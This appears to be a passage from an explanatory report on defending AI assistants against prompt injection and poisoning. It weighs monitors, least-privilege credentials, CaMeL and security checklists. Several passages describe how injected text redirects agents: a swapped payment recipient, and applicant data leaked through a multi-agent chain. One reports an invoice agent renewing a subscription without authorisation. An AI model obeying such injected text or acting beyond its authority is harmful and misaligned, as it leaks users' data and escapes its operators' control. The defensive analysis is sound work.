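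Later results show that models have become harder to attack, but adaptive attacks still succeed more often than fixed ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the two on a small open model, using the most successful attack of each kind against each defence. On average, fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time and adaptive ones 41.8%. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which frontier models did much better. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and about 3% succeeded. Every model was successfully attacked, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%.

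By autumn 2026, attacks reused from one public contest succeeded less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). The report then tested several models against a stronger automated attacker. None was fully robust, and all resisted less well as the attacker became more capable, so a low success rate today partly reflects the limits of current attackers.

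An attacker's chance of success also rises with the number of attempts. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 working as a programming agent, in which an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred, so some targets are evidently much harder to attack than others. Even so, the shop can't use the success rate of a single email as the likelihood of a successful injection over a year, because anyone can send it a hundred emails.

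Poisoning requires a different check, on where the training data came from. If the shop retrains its assistant on old correspondence, it can compute a fingerprint of each message on arrival, a short number that changes if anyone edits the message. It can store the fingerprints separately under a digital signature, then recompute them before training and discard any message whose fingerprint doesn't match. This stops an intruder from poisoning the training data by altering the archive. The shop also has to discard messages whose origin it can't establish, which may be a lot of data.

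A matching fingerprint proves only that a message hasn't changed since it arrived. In Microsoft's oil-futures example, false figures would have come from the genuine website and passed the check. At the solar plants, the signatures were valid but didn't cover the labels. The shop is in a worse position than either because strangers are a legitimate source of its data. It could limit how many messages each sender contributes to the training set, but that only helps if attackers can't easily get more addresses.

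### Output monitoring

A monitor examines what the model produces. Some monitors hold back a suspicious reply, while others let it through and alert a person. They can catch an injection that got past the input checks, since the attack must eventually do something, such as open an unusual record or send data to a strange address. A monitor can also flag a reply that contains another customer's address, whether an attacker or a mix-up put it there.

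Monitoring may reveal an attack before it succeeds. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine their attempts, so a run of failed tool commands can be an early sign. To use such signs, the shop needs good records. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that use agents, recommends logging at least who started the task, which agent carried it out, what action it took, the action's destination, who approved it, and what changed.

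All this assumes that harmful outputs look different from normal ones, and that somebody reacts to the alarm in time. The second assumption often fails because attacks are rare. Imagine a large service that handles 1,000,000 requests a day, 10 of them malicious. Its monitor detects 90% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, which sounds respectable. Each day it raises 9 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones. If $p$ is the share of requests that are malicious, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alert is real is

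$$P(\text{malicious}\mid\text{alert})=\frac{p\,d}{p\,d+(1-p)\,f}$$

With $p = 0.00001$, $d = 0.9$ and $f = 0.01$, this comes to about 0.09%, or one alert in 1,100. At five minutes per alert, the service would need more than a hundred people working full days to check every alert.

The argument predates language models. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) considered a small network that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real. Axelsson expected staff to soon learn to ignore such a system, and mentions that burglars know to defeat an alarm during the day, when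 guards are used to false ones. The inputs were plausible guesses, which Axelsson calls subjective, but the conclusion holds for any rare event.

A better detection rate hardly helps the large service. A lower false-alarm rate does, and so does watching fewer things:

| What the monitor checks | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
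|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 requests | 90% | 1% | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| All 1,000,000 requests | 100% | 1% | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| All 1,000,000 requests | 90% | 0.001% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 1,000 consequential actions | 90% | 1% | 9 | 10 | 48% |

The last row uses the same mediocre monitor as the first, but checks only the thousand requests a day that lead to a consequential action, such as a payment or a message to a new recipient. This works if all ten attacks have to pass through one of those actions, because an attack that does its harm through an ordinary reply would never reach the monitor. The service needs a threat model to establish whether that condition holds.

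A second monitor that rechecks the alerts would also help. With the same error rates, it would leave about 8 true alerts and 100 false ones if the two monitors make mistakes independently, but two classifiers with similar training probably don't. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still got past several detectors used together.

Even a business as small as the shop has this problem. Suppose it receives 200 emails a day and, as before, has a 50% chance of receiving a malicious one in the coming year. A monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise two false alarms a day. Someone could easily check those, but over the year they would see about 730 false alarms and, more likely than not, no real one. An exact rule would be less of a burden. An alarm that sounds when the assistant opens more than five customers' records for one email should almost never go off in normal use, so people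 may still pay attention when it does.

An alarm can also come too late. Once the assistant has emailed a customer's address to a stranger, the shop can't take it back. Holding every flagged reply until someone has read it would prevent that, but would delay each honest customer whom the monitor flags by mistake. A quick response also needs preparation. OpenAI notes that stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate operations. A credential the agent has already passed to another service may keep working after the agent has stopped.

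### Access management

Access management starts by giving the assistant its own account, so that the database can distinguish its requests from those of the staff. The shop then decides what that account may do. OpenAI describes an arrangement in which each request creates a task with its own token, which records who asked, which agent is doing the work and what the task allows. The agent's software exchanges the token for a narrower credential that works for one resource and one kind of action, and soon expires. The software never needs to give the model this credential, so nobody can trick the model into revealing it.

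In the shop, an email from Anna would create a task that lets the assistant read Anna's orders for ten minutes. If the email contains an injection, the model may well request Ben's record. The database rejects the request however the email is worded, because it checks the credential, not the email. The same check would also stop an accidental mix-up between two customers.

Restricting which records the assistant can open can reduce risk much more than filtering injections. Suppose the $400,000 loss from the first section is the cost of leaking all 8,000 customers' records, or $50 each. At a 5% yearly likelihood, the expected loss is $20,000 a year, and a classifier that stops half of all injections cuts it to $10,000. If the assistant can open only the sender's record, an attacker has to forge a customer's address and gets only one record, so the expected loss at the same likelihood is $2.50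 a year. An attacker who forges thousands of addresses could still do serious damage, so the shop should also limit the number of lookups per hour.

In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) tested an agent built on GPT-5.1 in four risky scenarios, running each scenario ten times with a safeguard and ten times without.

| Scenario | Safeguard | Unsafe runs without it | Unsafe runs with it |
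|---|---|---|---|
| Agent uses a more powerful tool than the task needs | List of allowed tools | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| File contains injected instructions | Content filter | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Secrets are readable in the agent's environment | Removal of the secrets | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Script sends secrets out | Policy check on scripts | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The safeguards that restricted tools, secrets or scripts did best. The content filter was also by far the slowest, because the agent kept retrying to get around the filtered text. But each safeguard was tested in a different scenario, so the table doesn't show how they compare against the same threat. With only ten runs, a difference like the one between 9 and 5 would turn up by chance about one time in seven. The result fits the reasoning about Anna and Ben, but is weak evidence by itself.

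Query limits are the form of access management most relevant to model extraction. If copying a model takes 100,000 queries and each account can send 1,000 a day, an attacker needs 100 days with one account but only one day with 100 accounts. The limit's effectiveness therefore depends on how hard it is to open accounts. The limit must also be high enough for the heaviest honest user.

The shop can require a person's approval for the riskiest actions, which assumes that the person reads each request. Li and colleagues note that users accept the vast majority of permission requests, which wears down their attention. The request also has to show the right details. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to pay a bill, and an injected message replaces the recipient's account with the attacker's. The payment tool and the amount are what the user expected, so a person who sees only "Allow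 payment of $100?" would approve it, as would a program that checks only whether the agent may use the payment tool. OpenAI similarly advises showing the reviewer the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination.

Access management depends on permissions matching what the organisation wants to allow. In OpenAI's example of a mismatch, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The supplier and the amount may both be within the payment system's limits, but nobody authorised the agent to enter into a contract. Permissions can also leave a route open, as when OpenClaw's email tool ran outside the sandbox.

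Tight permissions make an assistant less useful. If it can open only the sender's record, it can't help a customer who writes from a new address, or a husband who asks about his wife's order. Staff have to handle those emails. If there are too many, employees may start pasting customers' details into an AI tool the shop doesn't control. OpenAI warns of this effect, and suggests starting with a narrow purpose and widening access as evidence grows that the limits work.

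### Limits on what an agent may combine

Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. For example, an agent that can both read customer records and send email can leak the records. Some defences build limits on such combinations into the agent's design.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) addresses the threat that injected text will make an agent send out private data or do other serious damage. The attack requires an agent that can (A) process untrustworthy input, (B) access sensitive systems or private data, and (C) change something or communicate with the outside. The rule allows an agent at most two of these in one session. An agent that needs all three must not act alone and requires, at a minimum, a person's approval or some other reliable check. In attack-tree terms, A, B and C must all succeed together, so removing any one stops the attack.

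The shop's assistant has all three, because it reads strangers' emails (A), queries the customer database (B) and sends replies (C). The shop could drop C by having staff approve each reply, or drop B by removing access to the database and limiting the assistant to general questions. Dropping A would mean accepting email only from trusted senders, which makes no sense for customer service, though Meta suggests it for a personal email assistant.

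The credential for Anna's orders applies David C's rule about privileges and is a middle option between these choices. It largely removes B with respect to Anna, so the assistant can reply without approval as long as the shop verifies who is writing. Meta's rule doesn't explicitly cover this case.

Designers can easily apply the rule before anybody knows which injections will work, but it covers only their most serious consequences. Without the database, the shop's assistant could still be manipulated into promising a stranger a refund. Meta lists misinformation, spam and the agent's mistakes among the problems that need other controls. It also concedes that a design that satisfies the rule can fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it.

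CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, lets an agent have all three properties but controls how they interact. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains it with the task of finding Bob's address in a chat channel and sending him a message about a meeting. CaMeL handles such a task in four steps.

1. A *privileged* model reads the user's request, but none of the messages in the channel. It writes a short program: fetch the messages, extract Bob's address, send the text to that address.
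2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the messages.
3. A *quarantined* model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns an address. The interpreter stores the address with a tag that records where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before the interpreter sends anything, it checks the tags against a policy, which may forbid sending to an address from an untrusted source.

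An injection in the channel reaches only the quarantined model. It can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model wrote the program before anyone opened the messages. It can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, which the tags are meant to catch. But a legitimate address from the same channel has the same tag, so either the policy blocks both or somebody has to confirm the recipient.

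CaMeL suits the shop's routine work. The same program could handle every order enquiry by extracting the order number, looking it up among the sender's orders, and replying to the sender. CaMeL is less well suited to tasks where the email's contents determine which steps the assistant should take, because those contents are untrusted.

Estimates of CaMeL's effect on performance vary. Narisetty and colleagues report that, in the original results, an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test of injection attacks, against 84% without it, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. Li and colleagues measured a running-time overhead of 12.95 times for CaMeL and 1.63 times for ToolFence, their own competing system. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest loss of usefulness. On professional tasks shared by several agents, the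 success rate fell with CaMeL by 21.6 percentage points on average over five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest.

In a separate security test, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL cut the average success rate of injections from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of that improvement came from two older models, which had started with rates of 36.1% and 24.6%. The two strongest models had started at only 1.5% and 0%. However, the test used fixed attacks, and Kurakin's results show that a low success rate on such attacks guarantees little, so CaMeL may still be worth a large loss of usefulness in a strong model. The stronger reason to use CaMeL is that its protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

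CaMeL depends on trusted and untrusted material being labelled correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed how this can fail with three agents, each running CaMeL. A coordinating agent requested information on job applicants from a database agent, then instructed a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. An injection in the database ended up in the summary. The coordinator had treated the summary as untrusted data, but it included the text in its instructions to the notification agent, which treats all instructions from the coordinator as trusted. The notification agent then also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL in their tests worked this way.

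They propose giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, and having the interpreter reject any instruction that contains output from a tool. After that change, no attack succeeded, and usefulness fell by a further 3.2 points on average. Narisetty and colleagues point to a simpler way for labels to go wrong. If somebody tricks a user into pasting hostile text into their own request, the system labels the attacker's words as the user's.

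CaMeL's policies are also limited in what they can express. CaMeL checks each tool command when it comes up. Nikolaou and colleagues observe that this doesn't naturally capture a requirement on the whole task, such as that an agent must resolve or escalate every security incident before it finishes. Their extension examines the program before it runs and prompts the privileged model to repair it if it would break such a rule.

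Researchers have tested classifiers against adaptive attackers much more than they have tested defences outside the model. Narisetty and colleagues ran one small trial of Progent, a system that checks each tool command against a set of privilege rules. Progent reduced the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack adapted to Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. These results are encouraging, but the trial used one small model and one handwritten attack, so a more determined attacker might still succeed.

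### Layered controls in Google Workspace

Google combines most of these controls in Workspace, its suite of email and office programs, where the Gemini model can read users' messages and documents. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes four kinds of defence. The first is a set of fixed rules that require the user to confirm certain actions, clean up web addresses and restrict which tools Gemini may use in sequence. The others are machine-learning classifiers, language models instructed to look for attacks, and further training that makes Gemini better at ignoring injected commands.

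Google can change some layers faster than others. When a new attack appears, engineers can block it by editing the configuration of the fixed rules, for instance by adding a pattern that matches the attack's text. David C distrusts this kind of phrase-blocking, and a reworded attack would probably get past it, but it makes sense as a stopgap because retraining a classifier or a model takes longer. In the meantime, Google generates variants of the new attack and uses some for retraining and others for testing.

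Google learns of new attacks from its own testers, automated attack programs, outside researchers who receive rewards, and public reports. To test whether a change to a defence helps, it simulates attacks on programs such as Gmail and Docs with the defence on and then off. A shop could run similar tests on a small scale and would learn more from them than from a supplier's general claims.

Gavish says that the further training has made attacks on Gemini less successful, but doesn't publish the success rates, so outsiders can't judge how much each layer adds. The Google DeepMind tests by Kurakin and colleagues don't show this either, because they measured only the Gemini models, with the defences outside them switched off. In Workspace, a confirmation request or a blocked web address might still have stopped an attack that fooled Gemini in those tests.

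## What do control checklists do well, and what do they miss?

The shop doesn't have to invent its controls, because standards bodies and industry groups publish long lists of them. RAND's *Appendix D. Key Sources and Recommended Reading*, the reading list of a guide to AI security, includes 23 frameworks and standards. Some of these list controls, such as limiting how often each user may query a model, and others list risks, which are things that can go wrong. A reader can start work on a control straight away, but before acting on a risk, the reader has to find out whether it exists in their own system and what would reduce it.

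### Four current lists

NIST's overlays are lists of controls that draw on SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security and privacy controls, in which each control has a code (least privilege is AC-06). NIST also publishes baselines, which are selections from the catalogue for systems where a failure would do low, moderate or high harm. An overlay adapts such a selection to one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* sets out plans for five overlays, covering generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. (The title follows an executive order of September 2026 that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".) Only the overlay for predictive models has any text so far, an annotated outline in which NIST (2026) gives 11 worked entries and names 48 more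 candidates.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard also known as EN 304 223, is a list of controls too, though it states many of them broadly. Its 13 principles range from staff training and design to the disposal of old models. Each principle contains provisions that use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. One provision requires developers and operators to analyse the threats to their systems and manage the risks, so an organisation can't comply without some form of threat modelling. Another requires operators to apply controls to the risks they have found, taking into account the cost and how much risk they are willing to accept.

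The OWASP Top 10 is a list of risks, although it includes attack scenarios and mitigations for each. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, security teams use it to check the coverage of their threat models and simulated attacks. For the latest edition, OWASP (2026) compared its experts' judgement with thousands of real incidents, but the order doesn't depend only on frequency. Prompt injection ranks first despite few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

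The AI Controls Matrix, from an industry group, the Cloud Security Alliance, is the most detailed of the four, with 247 control objectives in 18 domains. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) gives four steps for using it. An organisation identifies its AI systems, selects the controls that apply to them and to its role (such as model provider or AI customer), puts those controls in place, and checks the result with a questionnaire of 320 questions. The selection step doesn't depend on the organisation's own threat model, although the matrix shows which threats each control addresses. One control does require organisations to plan their independent audits according to risk (Cloud Security Alliance, *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)*).

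Threat modelling can also be a checklist item. NIST's moderate baseline leaves it out, but the draft overlay adds it and assumes that the organisation already has a risk management process. The Secure Controls Framework, a much larger catalogue, includes *AI Threat Modeling & Risk Assessment* as one of its 1,534 controls.

### What checklists do well

Much of the evidence on checklists comes from Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme that certifies organisations for having five basic controls. *Government urges businesses to adopt Cyber Essentials* lists them as firewalls, secure configuration, software updates, user access control and malware protection. None is specific to AI, but the computers that run an AI assistant need them as much as any others.

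A shopkeeper can install software updates without knowing who might attack or why. This matters because many organisations have nobody who could build a threat model. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), commissioned by the UK's technology ministry (DSIT), includes a survey of 516 organisations that had never held a certificate, 72% of which used no other security scheme, standard or set of principles. For a small firm in that position, the realistic alternative to a checklist is probably no analysis at all.

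Checklists also catch things that competent people forget. In interviews for the same evaluation, certified organisations said the process had shown them weaknesses they hadn't noticed. The evaluation also included a survey of 53 organisations that were certified to ISO 27001, a broader standard for managing information security, but not to Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42% said they met only some of the five basic controls. The sample is small, but it suggests that even organisations with a formal security programme can lack basic controls.

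Some checklist items cover threats that the team would not have raised. The shop's team could spend a day on what might go wrong while the assistant is running and never consider what happens after the shop replaces it. ETSI's last principle requires an organisation to securely delete a system's data and configuration when it retires the system. This might prompt the team to ask whether a former supplier still holds years of customers' emails.

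Outsiders can check a list more easily than a threat model. A buyer can compare two suppliers' answers to the same 320 questions, whereas threat models of two systems are hard to compare. Bregkou describes two levels of certification for the matrix, the first based on a self-assessment and the second on an independent audit. Standard questions could help many buyers, since only 14% of UK businesses review the risks from their immediate suppliers, according to the NCSC's brochure *Cyber Essentials*.

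In the brochure, Chris Ensor, a deputy director at the National Cyber Security Centre, also describes how the five controls came about. Government investigators had studied attacks on several large organisations. The attackers were capable, but their techniques were far from advanced, and at least one of the five controls would have stopped each attack from progressing. The designers then chose an explicit threat model, an attack from the internet with publicly known tools. Other people suggested many more controls, and the designers judged each one by whether it would make a tangible difference against that attack. They kept to the original five, recognising that every addition would make the scheme harder and more expensive to follow. Users of the list benefit from this threat model without having to build one themselves, provided their attackers resemble the ones it assumes.

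### Evidence from insurance claims and breaches

Ensor reports that organisations with the five controls are 92% less likely to claim on cyber insurance than those without them. The DSIT evaluation gives an earlier figure of 80% fewer claims, based on 2022 data for organisations with the same insurance policy. The shared policy rules out differences in coverage, but most certified organisations had chosen certification. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that fewer than 1% of eligible UK organisations held a certificate in early 2024, so those that did are unlikely to be typical. They also worry more about attacks. In the DSIT surveys, current and former certificate holders rated their concern at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for organisations that had never joined the scheme.

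Still, this self-selection would have to be very strong to explain the whole gap. If certified organisations make 80% fewer claims, the others claim five times as often. Suppose the controls do nothing, and the gap arises only because careless organisations make up 5% of the certified group and 50% of the rest. Careless organisations would then have to claim 17 times as often as careful ones:

$$\frac{0.5 + 0.5 \times 17}{0.95 + 0.05 \times 17} = \frac{9}{1.8} = 5$$

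That is a lot to attribute to general carefulness, so the controls probably do prevent some claims, though perhaps far fewer than 80%.

Self-selection is less of a concern with St James's Place, a UK pensions and life company. It asked the more than 2,800 businesses in its network to get the stricter version of the certificate, which includes independent testing. In the NCSC brochure, the company's security director reports about 80% fewer incidents. There was no comparison group, so part of the drop may have had other causes.

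The DSIT evaluation also cites a 2015 study by Such and colleagues, in which the five controls mitigated 99% of vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit from the internet. The designers chose the controls for such attacks, so the result confirms that the list works as intended. The result has little bearing on prompt injection, which can arrive in an ordinary email that the firewall is supposed to let through.

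The best-known figures for AI systems come from IBM's annual survey of organisations that have suffered a data breach. IBM (2025) found that 13% had suffered a breach of AI models or applications, and that 97% of those lacked proper AI access controls. In the next edition, more than 20% had suffered a breach targeting AI (IBM, 2026), and 92% of those had inadequate access controls (Joos, 2026).

The 92% sounds decisive, but its meaning depends on how common such controls were among everyone else. ASIS's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports that only 40% of the organisations used access controls on AI models at all. Imagine 1,000 organisations from the survey, 200 of which had an AI breach. Of those 200, 184 lacked proper controls and 16 had them. The comparison then depends on how many of the 1,000 had proper controls:

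| Organisations with proper controls | AI breaches among those with them | AI breaches among those without |
|---|---|---|
| 400 of 1,000 | 16 of 400 (4%) | 184 of 600 (31%) |
| 100 of 1,000 | 16 of 100 (16%) | 184 of 900 (20%) |

Access controls look very effective in the first case but make almost no difference in the second. The 40% figure covers organisations with any access controls on AI, and some of those controls may not have been "proper", so the true effect could lie anywhere between the two rows or beyond the second. An organisation may also judge its controls inadequate because it has just had a breach.

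The 2026 survey is also limited because all 602 organisations in it had suffered a breach, as IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* explains. It leaves out organisations that avoided breaches, perhaps thanks to good controls. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* similarly notes that the report's figures link identity and access management to breaches that cost about $226,000 less than average, but don't establish that it caused the saving. The better reason to restrict an assistant's access is still the mechanism shown in the example of Anna and Ben.

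### What checklists miss

An organisation can satisfy a checklist item and still be open to attack. ETSI requires that an AI system have only the permissions it needs to function. The shop's assistant needs to look up orders, so an inspector might approve an account that can read the orders of all 8,000 customers. The same provision requires a risk assessment of those permissions. Someone who did this properly would ask how an attacker could use the account through a malicious email, and would probably find the problem.

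A checklist item may also rest on assumptions that don't hold for the reader's system. In NIST's draft overlay, the entry on detecting unauthorised commands recommends checking incoming data for system commands, much as engineers detect SQL injection. That makes sense for sensor readings, the data in one of the overlay's two use cases. The other use case is software that screens job applicants' CVs. If a company uses a language model for this, a CV can contain an instruction in plain English, as in David C's example, and a check for system commands won't find it. NIST plans to cover language models in a separate overlay, but until then a company could follow the existing entry fully and still be exposed.

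Long lists of controls don't help much in deciding where to spend effort. If the shop had 20 working days for security and divided them evenly among the matrix's 247 objectives, each would get about 40 minutes. Restricting the assistant to the sender's own record might take several days, but in the earlier example it removed nearly all of the expected loss. Selecting controls by role would shorten the list, but it wouldn't show the shop that that restriction deserves most of its time.

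Lists also fall behind new designs. NIST published the concept paper for its overlays in August 2025 and planned to release the first full drafts for comment by the end of June 2026. In late October, the newest document on the project's page was still the January outline, which doesn't cover generative assistants or agents. NIST expects to finish the series in 2027, whereas MITRE now updates its ATLAS catalogue every month. Consultation gives a standard broad support and causes some delay, but people who build agents now can't wait for the overlay.

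Even a requirement to do threat modelling can become a checklist item, which a company could satisfy with a document that nobody has opened since the product's launch. ETSI partly guards against this by requiring the risks to be reassessed whenever someone adds or updates a setting, and by recommending regular reviews.

### The Berryville list of 78 risks

In January 2020 the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning released *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*. The paper diagrams a generic machine-learning system with nine components and lists 78 specific risks to them, along with controls for some of the risks and components. It also identifies the top ten risks and separately lists ten risks to the system as a whole.

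Shostack, reviewing it in the Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Model Thursday*, thought it an important step but found the long list hard to use. Some entries overlap. Raw data, for example, has one risk called "data confidentiality" and another called "storage", and a reader worried about theft of stored data can't easily tell which applies. Other risks, such as tampering with inputs, recur across components. The entries also differ in kind. Text encoding is something an attacker could exploit, storage is a place where things go wrong, and legal trouble is a consequence.

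These differences matter when a team counts or ranks risks. Suppose a thief copies the shop's training data and a regulator then fines the shop. With a list like this, the team might record a confidentiality risk, a storage risk and a legal risk, and so score one chain of events three times. In an attack tree, the fine would be part of the harm at the top and the theft one of the routes below it.

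Shostack compared the 78 risks to a library, whereas STRIDE is a short prompt that people can keep in mind as they examine a diagram. He concluded that the Berryville work was better seen as an analysis than as a tool for analysis, although someone could build a tool from its core. The work is a threat model of a generic system, so a team can learn from it about machine learning in general but still has to work out how its own system differs. No generic diagram would include the shop's courier notes, for example, so a list based on one would miss that route to the assistant.

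Shostack also suspected that the list would suit specialists in machine-learning security better than ordinary engineers or security staff, and noted that someone could test this. A long catalogue may therefore lack the main advantage of a checklist like Cyber Essentials, which is that people without expertise can use it.

### Combining a baseline with a threat model

The usual way to combine a checklist with a threat model is to start from a common baseline and use the threat model to justify adding, strengthening or leaving out controls. NIST calls this *tailoring*.

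An overlay does part of the tailoring for a class of systems. Each entry in NIST's draft states whether the control is already in the moderate baseline, when in a model's life it applies, what it assumes, how to adapt it, and which attacks in NIST's taxonomy it addresses. Of the 11 worked entries, five are in the baseline and six are additions. Vulnerability scanning, for example, is in the baseline, but the catalogue lets each organisation decide how often to scan. The overlay suggests scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals based on a risk assessment. NIST expects organisations to refine the result for their own systems.

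*SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a MITRE report, also starts from threats. It uses ATLAS to identify the dangers that AI brings into a system, then selects controls from NIST's standards to match the level of risk.

The shop could do the same on a small scale. It would keep the five Cyber Essentials controls, strengthen user access control so that the assistant can open only a verified sender's record, and add the hourly limit on lookups. It could leave out the controls that protect a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because it rents its model and never holds the weights.

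Leaving a control out is safest when the asset or the route doesn't exist, which the team can confirm on its diagram. The team should write down the reason, since it may stop being true, for instance if the shop later trains its own model. Sometimes an organisation needs a substitute for a control. Cyber Essentials has introduced a way for large organisations to be certified if they can't implement one of the five controls but can show that other measures give the same resilience to common attacks.

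The shop can't do all of this alone, because some threats come from inside a model it didn't build. ETSI requires developers to tell operators about threats they can't resolve, so operators can include them in their own threat models. If the shop's supplier can't rule out prompt injection, for example, the shop needs to know that before it connects the model to a database.

A short record can then link each threat to a control and a test. The shop's record for its most serious threat might look like this:

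| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat | Instructions in a stranger's email make the assistant send out another customer's record |
| Route | Inbox, assistant, customer database, reply |
| Related list entries | OWASP: prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency. NIST: AC-06, least privilege |
| Control | The assistant's credential opens only the verified sender's record and expires after ten minutes |
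| Assumption | The mail server correctly verifies senders |
| Test | Use test customer Anna's credential to request test customer Ben's record. The database must refuse and log the attempt |
| When to repeat | Before release, and after any change to the assistant's tools, the database or its permissions |
| Residual risk | Someone who takes over Anna's email account can obtain Anna's record |
| Owner | The shop's developer |

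The test sends the request directly to the database. If the team only sent the assistant a malicious email, the model might ignore it, and the team would not learn whether the database would have rejected the request. The assumption about verified senders needs a separate record and test, such as sending an email with a forged address.

Once a team has several of these records, it can look for gaps. If a threat has no control, the team must either deal with it or knowingly accept it. If a control has no test, nobody knows whether it works. A control with no matching threat may be unnecessary, but the team should find out why it was on the list before removing it, because the people who wrote the list may have known of an attack the team missed.

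## Does threat modelling lead to better security in practice?

The best evidence that threat modelling improves security in practice comes from New York City Cyber Command, which defends the computer systems of 143 city departments, agencies and offices. In *The Battle for New York*, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues taught threat modelling to 25 of its 67 staff in 2017 and then tracked what happened to the ideas those staff produced. Most other studies only count the threats that people or language models find on paper, which is a weaker measure.

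### The New York study

Before the study, Cyber Command relied mainly on commercial security products that met city and industry guidelines. None of the 25 participants had applied a threat modelling method. Stevens and colleagues taught them Center of Gravity, a method from military planning, in a one-hour class. They then gave each participant a one-hour session to apply it to their own job.

The method starts from an objective and the one asset on which everything else depends. The participant asks what that asset does, what it requires to do so, and what could prevent each requirement from being met. The participant then lists who or what could cause such a failure, including accidents, and writes a plan of defences.

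Participants took 37 minutes on average and proposed 147 defences in total. They said 33% were new, 31% improved on something the organisation already had, and 36% were already in place. The class and the session took 50 hours of staff time in total, or about half an hour for each of the roughly 94 new or improved defences.

Within 120 days, the organisation had introduced eight new kinds of control based on these plans. The researchers could measure the effect of three of them.

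| Defence | Result after 120 days |
|---|---|
| 1,331 sensors on computers that nobody had been monitoring | Detected 541 intrusion attempts, to which staff responded |
| A second login step for 80 accounts | Stopped attempts to take over five privileged accounts |
| A 24-hour trial in which outside researchers looked for flaws | Found three unknown flaws in a public web server, which staff fixed |

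The five accounts are the most convincing result. A second login step normally comes after the correct password, so the attackers had probably already entered the right passwords. The 541 intrusion attempts are harder to interpret. The engineer in charge of the sensors thought any of them could have led to a successful attack or an outage, but 347 had a severity rating below "high", and nobody knows how many would have done real harm.

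The study also had no comparison group. Participants volunteered, their leaders supported the project, and the organisation might have adopted some of the defences anyway. A second login step is a common measure that a good checklist could also have suggested. However, the organisation already complied with the applicable standards and still lacked these measures. Of the 25 participants, 13 were unsure which security policies and programmes applied to their work.

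Threat modelling therefore exposed gaps that compliance had left open. But neither the New York study nor the experiments below tested whether it does better than a checklist. To test that, researchers would have to give some teams a threat modelling class and others an equally long session with a good checklist, then follow both groups.

### How many threats people find with STRIDE

STRIDE had been in use for years before anyone outside Microsoft measured how well it worked. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen report in *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique* that Microsoft had published no figures on STRIDE's effectiveness. They had 57 master's students work in teams to analyse a system for publishing digital newspapers, using the catalogue of example threats that comes with STRIDE.

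In the first two years of the study, ten teams took part. On average, a team found 21 correct threats, reported 5 incorrect ones and missed 39. Scandariato and colleagues summarise this with two measures, which they average over the teams:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{correct}}{\text{correct}+\text{incorrect}}=0.81\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{correct}}{\text{correct}+\text{missed}}=0.36$$

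Most of the threats the teams listed were real, but their lists left out nearly two thirds of the threats that applied. The teams found 1.8 correct threats per hour of work, or half that including the time to write them up. In the third year, four teams analysed a version of the system that already had some security controls and did slightly worse, with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.31.

Low recall is worrying mainly because the students didn't seem to realise how much they had missed. They rated the steps of the method as easy or of normal difficulty. Teams that spent more time didn't find more threats, but teams that rated the search for threats as harder did, perhaps because they had understood the task better.

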